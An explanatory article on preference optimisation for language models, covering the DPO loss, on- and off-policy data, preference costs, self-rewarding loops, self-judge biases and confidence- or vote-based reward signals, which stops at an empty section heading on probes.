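# Self-generated preference signals and the limits of off-policy data in preference optimisation

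## What is preference optimisation, and who supplies the preferences?

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt, two answers and a label showing which is better. Training shifts the model towards answers like the better one and away from answers like the worse one. Developers use these methods after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to continue text, and usually after some fine-tuning on example answers. Comparisons suit qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as clarity or tact. They also suit the people and models that supply them because, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

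Paid annotators supplied the comparisons at first, and stronger models acting as judges did so later. A growing body of work now takes them from the model being trained, using its judgements of its own answers, the probabilities it assigns, or its internal activations. This saves money, but it is not obvious what a model can learn from itself. Reusing answers already written by another model or a person also saves money, but it is unclear how much a model can learn from text it would not have produced. Both doubts arise from how the training loss is calculated.

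### From a comparison to a loss

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, a view that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, take as the common ground of all such methods:

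π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

Multiplying the probabilities of hundreds of tokens gives a tiny number, so programs add their logarithms instead. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01 and log-probability −4.6. Researchers call the model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, when they treat it as a probability distribution over answers.

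Two answers to one prompt, one chosen and one rejected, make a preference pair. To learn from pairs, one needs an assumption about how preferences arise, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score, the reward r(x,y), and sets the chance that one answer beats another at

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has an even chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to both rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged, and the derivation below depends on this.

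The aim of training is to raise the reward without letting the policy drift too far from where it began. A frozen copy of the model, the reference policy π_ref, marks the starting point. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance from it: sample answers from the policy, take the log of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for each, and average. The result is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The objective is then to maximise

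average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β sets the price of departure. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate only on answers like those it was fitted to, and an unpenalised policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

The older method for this objective is reinforcement learning with a scalar reward. The policy samples an answer, a reward model or automatic checker scores it with a single number, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. This stage needs no preference pairs, but the policy must generate new answers throughout training.

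Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same optimum with neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. The derivation begins by solving the objective for a single prompt. Define

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. A little algebra turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its best value, zero, only when π equals π_opt. So the ideal policy is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.1 over a rival answer multiplies the odds between them by 2.7.

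Nobody can compute Z(x), because it runs over every possible text. DPO gets rid of it. Taking logs and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only their difference, cancels it. What is left expresses the probability of a preference through two policies alone. Put the trainable policy π in place of π_opt, fit it to the data by maximum likelihood, and the loss for a pair with chosen answer y_c and rejected answer y_r is

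loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log[π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)] ).

Each term inside the bracket is an implicit reward, equal to β times the log of the policy's probability of an answer divided by the reference policy's. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt.

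Partway through training with β = 0.1, the policy might give the chosen answer in a pair a log-probability 6 higher than the reference policy does (about 400 times the probability), and the rejected answer one 4 lower (about a fifty-fifth). The implicit rewards are then 0.6 and −0.4, so the margin is 1.0 and the loss is −log σ(1.0) = 0.31. The gradient pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down, and it scales both pushes by a weight, σ(−1.0) = 0.27. At the start of training the policy and the reference policy are identical, so the margin is zero, the loss is 0.69 and the weight is 0.5. If the implicit reward orders a pair correctly, the weight is below 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows; if it orders the pair wrongly, the weight is above 0.5. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, a version without this weight could make the model's output degenerate.

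The loss depends only on the margin. Log-ratios of −2 and −12 also give a margin of 1.0, even though both answers have become less probable. A chosen answer that the policy would almost never generate can therefore score higher than the rejected one and still be too rare to appear in samples.

The derivation also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived DPO's optimum without that assumption. If the chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently from two distributions, the optimum is the reference policy multiplied by (chosen distribution / rejected distribution) to the power 1/β. The make-up of the data therefore takes the place of the reward, and DPO moves probability towards answers that are more common among the chosen than the rejected. When β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference policy,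 the optimum is the distribution of chosen answers.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proves a different limitation of DPO and its close relatives, which apply the same regularisation to every prompt. Under fairly mild conditions, these methods cannot bring the policy closer to the ideal on prompts where the reference policy is poor without moving it away from the ideal on prompts where the reference policy is already ideal.

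### Who writes the answers and who ranks them

The loss takes in two answers and a label marking the preferred one, with no record of who wrote the answers or who ranked them. Who writes and who ranks are separate choices, though discussions of preference data often conflate them. In the experiments in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the policy, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, wrote two answers at every training step, and a large version picked the better one. The large version scored each pair in both orders and averaged the results, since judges of this kind tend to favour an answer for its position. Guo and colleagues contrast this setup with "self-rewarding" training, in which the policy also supplies the preference.

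Sometimes nobody ranks the answers, because the way a pair is made determines which one is preferred. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, had a model describe images and then had GPT-4V, a stronger model, correct the errors with as few changes as possible. The corrected description was the chosen answer and the original was the rejected one. Other work on the same problem does the reverse, adding errors to a correct description to produce the rejected answer. Lambert describes a simpler rule, used for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, in which the chosen answer comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion.

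Human rankings vary just as much in origin. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared several data sets of "human" preferences in *Human or Synthetic?*. In HelpSteer3, annotators compared assistants' answers under explicit guidelines. In SHP, the preferences come from Reddit scores: a comment counts as better if it outscored another on the same post despite arriving later. The researchers also built synthetic pairs by having one model write the answers and another vote on them. A ranking can also come from a model's internal states. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), existing pairs are relabelled by a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations.

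| Who wrote the answers | Who ranked them | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The current policy | A larger model | PaLM 2 experiments of Guo and colleagues |
| The current policy | The policy itself | Self-rewarding training |
| The policy before preference training | People | The original DPO recipe of Rafailov and colleagues |
| The policy (rejected) and a rewriter (chosen) | Nobody; the correction outranks the original | Image descriptions of Yang and colleagues |
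| Other assistants, or Reddit users | People | HelpSteer3 and SHP |
| Another model | A separate model | Synthetic pairs of Banerjee and colleagues |
| A large and a small model | Nobody; the large model's answer is chosen | Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 |
| Another model | A probe on activations | *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* |

### On-policy, off-policy, online and offline

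"On-policy" and "off-policy" describe where the answers come from (the first column of that table), regardless of who ranks them. But authors use the terms in at least two senses.

Guo and colleagues use the strict definition of on-policy data, which requires the current policy to have sampled both answers at the current training step. All other data are off-policy, including answers from the initial model, because training has since changed the policy. A fixed data set can therefore mismatch the policy from the start, if another model wrote the answers, and the mismatch grows as training proceeds. The initial mismatch is easy to measure. Guo and colleagues compared summaries from GPT-2 Large and the much stronger PaLM 2-S, and found that GPT-2 Large assigned clearly lower log-probabilities to PaLM 2-S's summaries than to its own.

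Yang and colleagues call an answer on-policy if the reference policy gives it a probability above some small threshold ε. This includes answers the model did not write but plausibly could have. They justify this by noting that fine-tuning does not change sampling probabilities very much. The definition suits their purpose, which is to bring an expert's corrections within the model's reach, but ε is hard to set. An ordinary 200-token answer, with a typical probability of 0.8 per token, has a total probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Any fixed threshold would class short answers as on-policy and long ones as off-policy almost regardless of content, so in practice the test has to allow for length.

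Practitioners use "on-policy" even more loosely. Lambert reports that in work on preference data, the term often means only that the answers come from the current family of models. The data for Tülu 3, an open model released in 2024, counted as on-policy because some of the answers came from the model being trained, though they were mixed into a larger pool from other models. Two papers can therefore both recommend on-policy data and mean different things. The safest default is the strict sense, extended to include answers from a very recent copy of the policy.

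Offline training uses a data set that is complete before training starts, while online training gathers new answers or preferences as it goes. Zhao and colleagues separate this distinction from the one between on-policy and off-policy, but many authors do not. *Humanline* (2025) uses "online" to mean "online and on-policy", as does much of the literature, and Guo and colleagues' definition of online learning requires sampling from the current policy.

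Online data are usually on-policy and offline data are usually off-policy, but there are exceptions. If a stronger model generates new answers for each batch while the policy trains, the process is online and off-policy. In the original DPO recipe, the model being trained generates all the answers once, people rank them, and training then runs on the fixed set. Those data are offline, but they are on-policy at the first step and become slightly more off-policy with each step after it.

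### What preferences cost

Human comparisons are expensive, though exact prices are hard to find. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that each costs about $1.30 in labour alone. They divided the amount a 2022 data-collection project paid its crowdworkers, at least $60,000, by the number of examples. Their synthetic pairs cost about one cent each for general helpfulness and two cents for summaries, including writing the conversation and both answers and collecting 32 votes from the judge.

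The cost gap between human and model labels used to be narrower. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated $0.06 for a preference label from GPT-4 and $0.67 for a human one. The earlier and later estimates use different methods and tasks, so the trend is only rough. Model labels are also not always cheap. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which priced sentiment labels rather than preferences, reported a quarter of a cent per example for a self-hosted model but about 36 cents for GPT-5.2 Pro, close to the cost of crowdworkers.

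Human expert rewriters probably cost the most per example, since they must find what is wrong and then write something better. In the same sentiment study, experts needed several hours just to refine existing labels, and labelling from scratch at scale would have been expensive and hard to staff. A strong model can do the rewriting instead, as GPT-4V did for Yang and colleagues.

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic preference data at equal budgets by training three models of seven to eight billion parameters. Synthetic pairs brought most of their benefit within the first few hundred dollars, then levelled off. On helpfulness, the human dataset HelpSteer3 outperformed them for two of the three models, but only at $13,000. On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data at any budget tested. SHP, a dataset built from Reddit scores, left every model worse than before training.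 These results call for some caution because the final grader was itself a language model. On a sample of 50 helpfulness comparisons, it agreed with two human annotators 72% and 76% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time. That agreement is respectable, but the grading and labelling models could still share biases.

Prices like these help explain why the field has moved from human preferences towards model-generated ones. The first systems relied on human labels. In 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, in which a model picks whichever of two answers better fits a written principle. It was followed by UltraFeedback, a public data set in which a frontier model rates the answers of other models. By Lambert's account, most of the popular data sets for DPO are now synthetic in this way. Companies still treat human data as a competitive advantage, and even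 a small contract with a data vendor can cost about $500,000. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but not very biased, whereas a model's are consistent but biased, for example towards text that resembles its own output.

Self-rewarding training, which appeared in 2024, removed the outside judge as well. The policy both writes and ranks the answers, so labelling requires only computation, but any bias the policy has towards its own style directly affects the training data.

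## How can a model judge its own answers?

The most direct way to get a preference from a model is to ask for one. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a training loop that does this, starting from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. In each round, the model writes four answers to every prompt and then grades them. The grading prompt awards up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and requires a short justification before the score. Because scores vary between attempts, the model grades each answer three times and the scores are averaged. The answer with the highest average becomes the chosen answer, the one with the lowest becomes the rejected answer, and the other two go unused. If all four averages are equal, the prompt yields no pair. The model is then trained on the pairs with DPO, and the new model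 writes and grades the answers in the next round.

The loop relied on human data and an outside model. Before the first round, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model wrote the grading examples itself, but the researchers kept only those that ranked answers as people had. This stage gave the model most of its skill as a judge. The grading examples raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of DPO raised it to 80.4% and then 81.7%. The researchers also used Claude 2 to compare checkpoints and decide when to stop training. The wording of the grading prompt mattered too. Before the model was trained on the grading examples, a multiple-choice version of the five-point scale gave only 26.6% agreement, compared with 65.1% for the prompt they used.

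On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.94% to 15.38% after the first round of DPO and to 20.44% after the second. The average answer became 2.3 times as long over the two rounds. Model judges tend to score long answers higher, so length may account for part of the gain, although the later models also did better in a small blind comparison by the researchers themselves. Mathematics and reasoning improved least. Training on pairs of answers helped, but training the model to imitate only the high-scoring answers did not.

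Later versions start from better models and control for length. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports a length-corrected win rate of 22.92% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before training. Four rounds of self-rewarding with length control raised it to 35.49%, and a version that also trains the model's judging reached 39.44%. Small models gain less. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), ordinary self-rewarding raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 2.99% to 3.93%, but the next round lowered it to 2.74%. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* that further rounds can also cause outright collapse.

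### Why checking can be easier than writing

Self-grading can help only if a model's grades contain information that its answers do not already reflect. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang et al., 2024) measures this with the generation-verification gap. A model generates many answers and checks each one, and the gap is the accuracy of the answers it approves minus the accuracy of all its answers. If 40% of all the answers are right and 55% of the approved ones are, the gap is 15 percentage points.

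*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives one reason to expect a model to be better at checking answers than writing them. Checking usually comes down to a choice between "true" and "false", while writing an answer takes a series of choices from the full vocabulary, any of which can go wrong. For some puzzles there is also a mathematical reason, since finding a solution takes far more computation than confirming one.

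However, the gap is far from universal. Song and colleagues gave small sudoku puzzles to four sizes of the open model Qwen-2. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers by its own checks added 17 percentage points. The three smaller models gained essentially nothing, even though checking a finished grid is mechanical. On school mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from nearly every kind of check, while medium and large models gained if they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point at every size.

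Davidson and colleagues' findings seem to contradict the trivia result. When they asked GPT-5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time, yet it accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. They also fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, and the models consistently became able to recognise a fact before they could state it. The most likely explanation for the conflict is that Davidson and colleagues supplied the true and false answers, whereas Song and colleagues had each model check answers it had written. Being able to recognise the right score doesn't help if the model never writes it, and the wrong answers a model writes are necessarily ones it considers probable. A self-judging loop is subject to the same difficulties because the model checks its own answers.

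### Checking image captions

Image description suits self-checking well because a common error, mentioning an object that is not in the picture, can be tested with a yes-or-no question. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that takes images and text, describe 500 photographs from COCO, a data set with labels for the objects in each image. The model mentioned at least one absent object in 49.0% of the captions. The researchers then asked the same model whether each of these objects was in the image, and deleted the object from the caption if the answer was "No". This cut the share of captions with invented objects to 36.0%.

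Chen and colleagues think habits of language explain the difference. In a long description of a living room, "a clock on the wall" is a likely next phrase whether or not the image shows one. A direct question about the clock ties the answer more closely to the image.

The self-check still missed most of the errors. Invented objects fell from 14.3% to 9.3% of all objects mentioned, which implies that the model denied fewer than two in five of the invented ones. The test was also lenient, because it used COCO labels to choose which objects to ask about. It did not measure how often the model would have denied an object that was really there.

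The training method that Chen and colleagues built on this result, OSCAR, searches for good captions one sentence at a time. The search grows a tree in which each branch is a possible next sentence. It follows branches that have scored well, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried, and at the end of a branch the model writes several new candidates. Each candidate gets a score with two parts:

- The sentence reward is the probability that the model answers "No" when asked whether the sentence mentions objects absent from the image.
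- The outcome reward depends on the whole caption, which the model completes from that point. If the caption names an absent object, the reward is zero. Otherwise it is a grade from 0 to 1 for consistency, fluency and lack of repetition.

Suppose the model gives "No" a probability of 0.9 for some sentence. If the completed caption gets a grade of 0.8, the sentence scores 1.7. If the completion adds a bottle that is not in the image, the sentence scores only 0.9. These values pass back up the tree, so an opening sentence loses value if it tends to lead to invented details later.

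The finished tree provides pairs of whole captions and pairs of single sentences. The caption with the highest total value becomes the chosen answer and the one with the lowest the rejected answer. At each point along the best path, the method also pairs the sentence on the path with the worst alternative, provided their values differ by at least 0.05. Both sentences follow the same opening text, which isolates the effect of one sentence. Each round yielded about 120,000 pairs for DPO. Over three rounds, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with invented objects fell from 49.0% to 32.0%, 28.6% and finally 27.6%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, it fell from 44.8% to 5.4%.

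OSCAR's signal is only partly self-generated. Its outcome reward includes a check in which a program compares the nouns in a completed caption with the COCO labels to find absent objects. One round of training with just the sentence reward and tree search reduced the rate of captions that name absent objects from 49.0% to 45.6%. Adding the outcome reward reduced it to 32.0%. The outcome reward and tree search without the sentence reward gave 44.0%, so the model's own judgement clearly contributes, but mostly in combination with the labels.

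Training on captions from a stronger model instead can make a model invent objects more often. In a pilot experiment, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10,000 descriptions by the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B. On AMBER, another test of invented objects, the share of captions with at least one such object rose from 31.2% to 62.7%. Training on LLaVA's own captions left the share almost unchanged at 30.6%, and training on the captions that OSCAR had chosen cut it to 15.4%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the stronger model describes details that the weaker one cannot detect, so the weaker one learns to guess.

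That explanation is plausible, but the increase probably overstates the harm. Invented objects rose only from 7.6% to 9.2% of all objects mentioned. If errors occur independently, these figures fit captions that name about twice as many objects as before, so each has more chances to contain an error. The pilot also used supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the better captions without any rejected answers or reference policy, so it does not show what DPO would do with the same material. In the same paper, POVID, a preference method that uses a GPT model, reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate on the COCO test from 49.0% to 33.6%.

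### Comparing long answers with short ones

Self-reflection preference optimisation is a simpler method that needs neither the tree nor the object labels. In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, Han, Hao and colleagues (2025) had a model write three captions for an image. A program listed the objects in each caption and turned them into questions such as "Is there a knife in the image?", which the same model then answered. Each "No" counted as a contradiction of the caption. The researchers compared the captions in pairs, used the one with fewer contradictions as the chosen answer, and discarded ties.

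The method relies on the model being right when it answers "No". Han and colleagues checked 100 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's short answers by hand and found that "No" was correct 94% of the time for whether an object was present, 80% for attributes such as colour, and 77% for relations such as position. These percentages are rough, because only 100 answers were split across the groups. They are still consistent with the OSCAR result that the model is usually right when it answers that an object is absent, but fails to reject many objects it has hallucinated.

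After training, 10.3% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions on AMBER contained invented objects. Han and colleagues usually compare this with a published starting rate of 36.4%, but their own run of the untrained model gave 29.4%, which is the fairer baseline. The method also used a second set of training data, in which the model answered questions about images and GPT-4 extracted the claims to check. This was outside help, although GPT-4 did not judge the claims. Training on captions alone, without GPT-4, lowered the rate to 12.5%, so most of the reduction came from the model's own yes-or-no answers.

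Counting contradictions favours captions that mention fewer objects, because they have fewer chances to be wrong. Han and colleagues tested this by requiring the chosen caption to make at least as many claims as the rejected one. The trained model then mentioned more of what was in the images (57.8% of the objects, against 50.2%), but 25.9% of its captions contained inventions. Much of the original improvement therefore seems to depend on letting the model prefer captions that claim less. The gains were also much smaller for a stronger model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which went from 26.6% to 25.2% on the same test. Neither the original LLaVA nor the trained version could reliably read small text or count objects, so neither could reliably check its own answers on such tasks, such as reading a parking meter.

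### Biases of a self-judge

A common objection to self-judging is that models favour their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* by having twelve models judge whether programs passed particular tests with known results. They compared how often each judge wrongly passed a failed test when the program was its own and when it came from an unrelated model. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake about its own programs, but 97% of its verdicts were correct overall, so the ratio compares two small error rates. The ratio was close to one for several other judges. On medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points out of 100.

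Some apparent self-preference arises because the question is hard for the judge. A model that got a question wrong is likely to be unsure when judging answers to it, whoever wrote them. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced each judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model and checked whether the judge's vote changed. On one set of general requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior answers an average 39.1% chance of winning, but only 6.8 percentage points remained after subtracting its votes for the other models' inferior answers. Across the earlier experiments they repeated, this uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the findings lost statistical significance.

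A fixed bias towards its own work would not change how a model ranks answers in a self-rewarding loop, because it wrote both answers in each pair and both scores would rise equally. A bias that was stronger for some of its answers than for others could change the order. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work linking self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the judge model. If the judge gives higher scores to more probable text, the loop will favour answers in the style the model already uses most.

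Length is one such preference, and the answers from Yuan and colleagues' model grew longer with every round. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that model judges' ratings of how wordy a text is correlated at 0.87 with its actual length, against 0.44 for human raters. This shows that model judges track length closely, but not that they reward it. Length control can prevent the growth. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the self-rewarding loop with length control kept answers at almost the same length from the first round to the fourth, while the win rate rose by more than eight points.

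Position bias is easier to handle. Song and colleagues found that their models picked the first of two answers 56% of the time on average, and considered this bias minor. Guo and colleagues offset it by judging each pair in both orders, and Yuan and colleagues avoided it by grading each answer separately. But separate grades bunch together. When Song and colleagues asked models to grade their own answers out of 10, every model's most common grade was 10. Answers with identical grades can't be used to form a preference pair.

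The hardest problem is that the writer and the judge have the same gaps in knowledge. Even models from different companies make some of the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were wrong about the same stock-market facts more than twice as often as chance would predict. A model that judges its own answers is even less independent. LLaVA, for example, failed to deny most of the objects it had invented. Averaging several grades from the same judge does not help if they all contain the same error.

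One response is to train the model to judge answers as well as write them. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the model also compares its own judgements with one another, and DPO trains it on pairs of better and worse judgements as well as pairs of answers. This version reached 39.44%, four points above self-rewarding with length control alone. This training can make judgements more careful and consistent, but the model assessing them still has the same knowledge as the model that wrote them. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) compares a model's written grades with its implicit reward from DPO, which can disagree with them.

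Combining different kinds of checks also helps a little. For the largest Qwen-2 model, Song and colleagues found gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points when each of three self-checks was used alone, and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five model families reduced self-preference without removing it. Such a panel adds knowledge that the model lacks, but it also reintroduces the external judges that self-judging was meant to avoid, along with their cost.

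## What preference signals lie in a model's probabilities and hidden states?

A model can supply preferences without stating a judgement. After DPO training, anyone who has the trained policy and its reference policy can compute an implicit reward for any new answer. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced DICE, a method that uses this reward to rank a model's own new answers and then trains the model on the ranking.

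In each round, the policy writes 16 answers to every prompt. As in the self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues, the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair for DPO, but here the score is the implicit reward. The policy from the start of the round serves as the new reference, so the next round's rewards compare the two most recent policies and measure what the latest training changed. Suppose training raised one answer's log-probability from −60 to −50 and another's from −30 to −28. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 1.0 and 0.2, so the first answer ranks higher, although the model is still far more likely to write the second.

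This ranking strongly favours long answers. In the first round, chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. DICE therefore subtracts a penalty proportional to length, and a random search sets its strength so that chosen and rejected answers are about equally long. This reduced the average difference to 21 characters. To keep the model from forgetting its earlier training, DICE also replays old preference pairs, which made up half of the mixture in the best setting for one of the models. These pairs came from UltraFeedback, where a model supplied the ratings, although Chen, Liu and colleagues describe them as human data.

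Two rounds raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.69% to 20.71% for Zephyr-7B-beta and from 18.20% to 27.55% for a version of Llama-3-8B. When the same models instead graded their answers by writing a score from 0 to 5, two rounds raised the win rates to only 14.14% and 21.80%. Chen, Liu and colleagues suspect that this scale was too coarse to separate good answers. They also chose β for each method by its AlpacaEval 2 score, so all these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

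Much of DICE's gain depends on the length penalty. After one round without replay, Zephyr reached 18.88% with the penalty but only 13.32% without it. Adding replay to the penalised version raised the 18.88% result by only 0.15 points in that round.

The implicit reward was fairly good at ranking the model's own answers. On 500 pairs, it agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a conventional reward model trained on the same data. But this ability comes from the preference labels in the first DPO run, which the implicit reward extends to new answers. Chen, Liu and colleagues warn that the loop can collapse if that first run went badly, and they saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the implicit reward more modestly, to select existing pairs whose two answers have similar implicit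 rewards.

### Certainty as a reward

A model that has never seen a preference label still assigns probabilities to tokens, and these can be used to measure its confidence. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) collect the formulas that researchers have used as rewards. In the table, p_t is the model's distribution over the next token at step t, y_t is the token it picked, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability.

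| Signal | Reward for one answer |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Average over t of KL(U ‖ p_t) |
| Token entropy | Minus the average over t of the entropy H(p_t) |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) × Σ log p_t(y_t) |
| Sequence probability | p₁(y₁) × p₂(y₂) × … × p_T(y_T) |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common among the samples, otherwise 0 |
| Semantic clusters | Share of the samples that have the same meaning as this one |

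If a vocabulary has only four tokens, with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.94 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. An even spread would give 1.39 and complete certainty would give 0. Self-certainty is the average of ln(0.25/p) over the four tokens, which is (−1.03 + 3 × 0.92)/4 = 0.43, compared with 0 for an even spread. Entropy and self-certainty are the same whichever token the model then picks, but the log-probability is −0.36 for the most likely token and −2.30 for any of the others.

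Entropy and self-certainty usually rank distributions in the same order of certainty, but not always. The distribution (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) is more certain than (0.7, 0.28, 0.01, 0.01) by entropy, where lower means more certain (0.59 against 0.70). It is less certain by self-certainty, where higher means more certain (0.90 against 1.32), because self-certainty rises steeply as any token's probability approaches zero.

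Sequence probability favours short answers because each extra token shrinks the product of token probabilities. Averaging the log-probability over the tokens corrects for this.

Each of these numbers can serve directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. It can also rank several answers to the same prompt, with the highest- and lowest-ranked answers forming a preference pair. Both uses assume that the model is right more often when it is confident. If it is confidently wrong, the signal rewards the mistake, and continued training makes the model more confident in its original answer.

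### Agreement between answers

Agreement signals compare several answers to the same question. They are useful if wrong answers tend to differ from one another, because answers that match are then more likely to be right. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem eight times, and five solutions end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9. A majority vote gives each of the five a reward of 1 and the other three a reward of 0. Semantic clustering groups answers by meaning and rewards each solution with its group's share of the total, so solutions ending in 12 get 5/8, those ending in 15 get 2/8 and the one ending in 9 gets 1/8.

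Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method, then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The majority-vote reward becomes +0.77 for each solution ending in 12 and −1.29 for each of the rest. The cluster-size reward becomes +0.76 for each solution ending in 12, −1.07 for each ending in 15 and −1.68 for the one ending in 9, so training pushes down the solution ending in 9 harder than each solution ending in 15.

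*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (ScPO; Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) instead turns the votes into a preference pair. It uses one of the five solutions ending in 12 as the chosen answer and the solution ending in 9 as the rejected one. In the first round on mathematics, a problem yielded a pair only if its most common answer had at least half the votes. The pair's weight in the loss is the difference in votes divided by the number of samples, here (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. A 7-1 split would give a weight of 0.75, and a 3-3-2 split would give no pair. The loss adds a term to DPO that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer.

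Two rounds of ScPO raised the accuracy of the Llama-3-8B base model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 41.17% to 63.91%. Training on pairs built from the known correct answers gave 64.29%, so the votes were nearly as useful as the correct answers for building pairs. Ranking the solutions with an outside reward model gave only 50.11%, and training the model to imitate the majority solutions, without rejected answers, gave 56.71%. A majority vote over eight answers from the model before ScPO gave 51.80%, so ScPO did more than teach the model to reproduce its original majority answers. Some of the gain may come from the base model learning to set out its solutions properly. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, accuracy rose by only 5.26 points, from 14.46% to 19.72%.

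ScPO doesn't need known correct answers to build its training pairs, but Prasad, Yuan and colleagues used about 800 solved GSM8K problems to choose settings and a checkpoint. They found that the model's answers became more consistent after each round, which left fewer to use as rejected examples. To find some, they had to sample eight extra solutions with more randomness.

Voting also requires a rule for when two answers count as the same, which is easy to define for numbers but hard for essays or advice. He and colleagues note that many general tasks have no suitable rule, which limits where voting can be used. *RobustFlow* (2025) extends the idea to workflows, the plans a model writes for a multi-step task, by comparing their structure. But it ranks workflows by how well they run and uses agreement only to break ties.

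### Reading preferences with a probe

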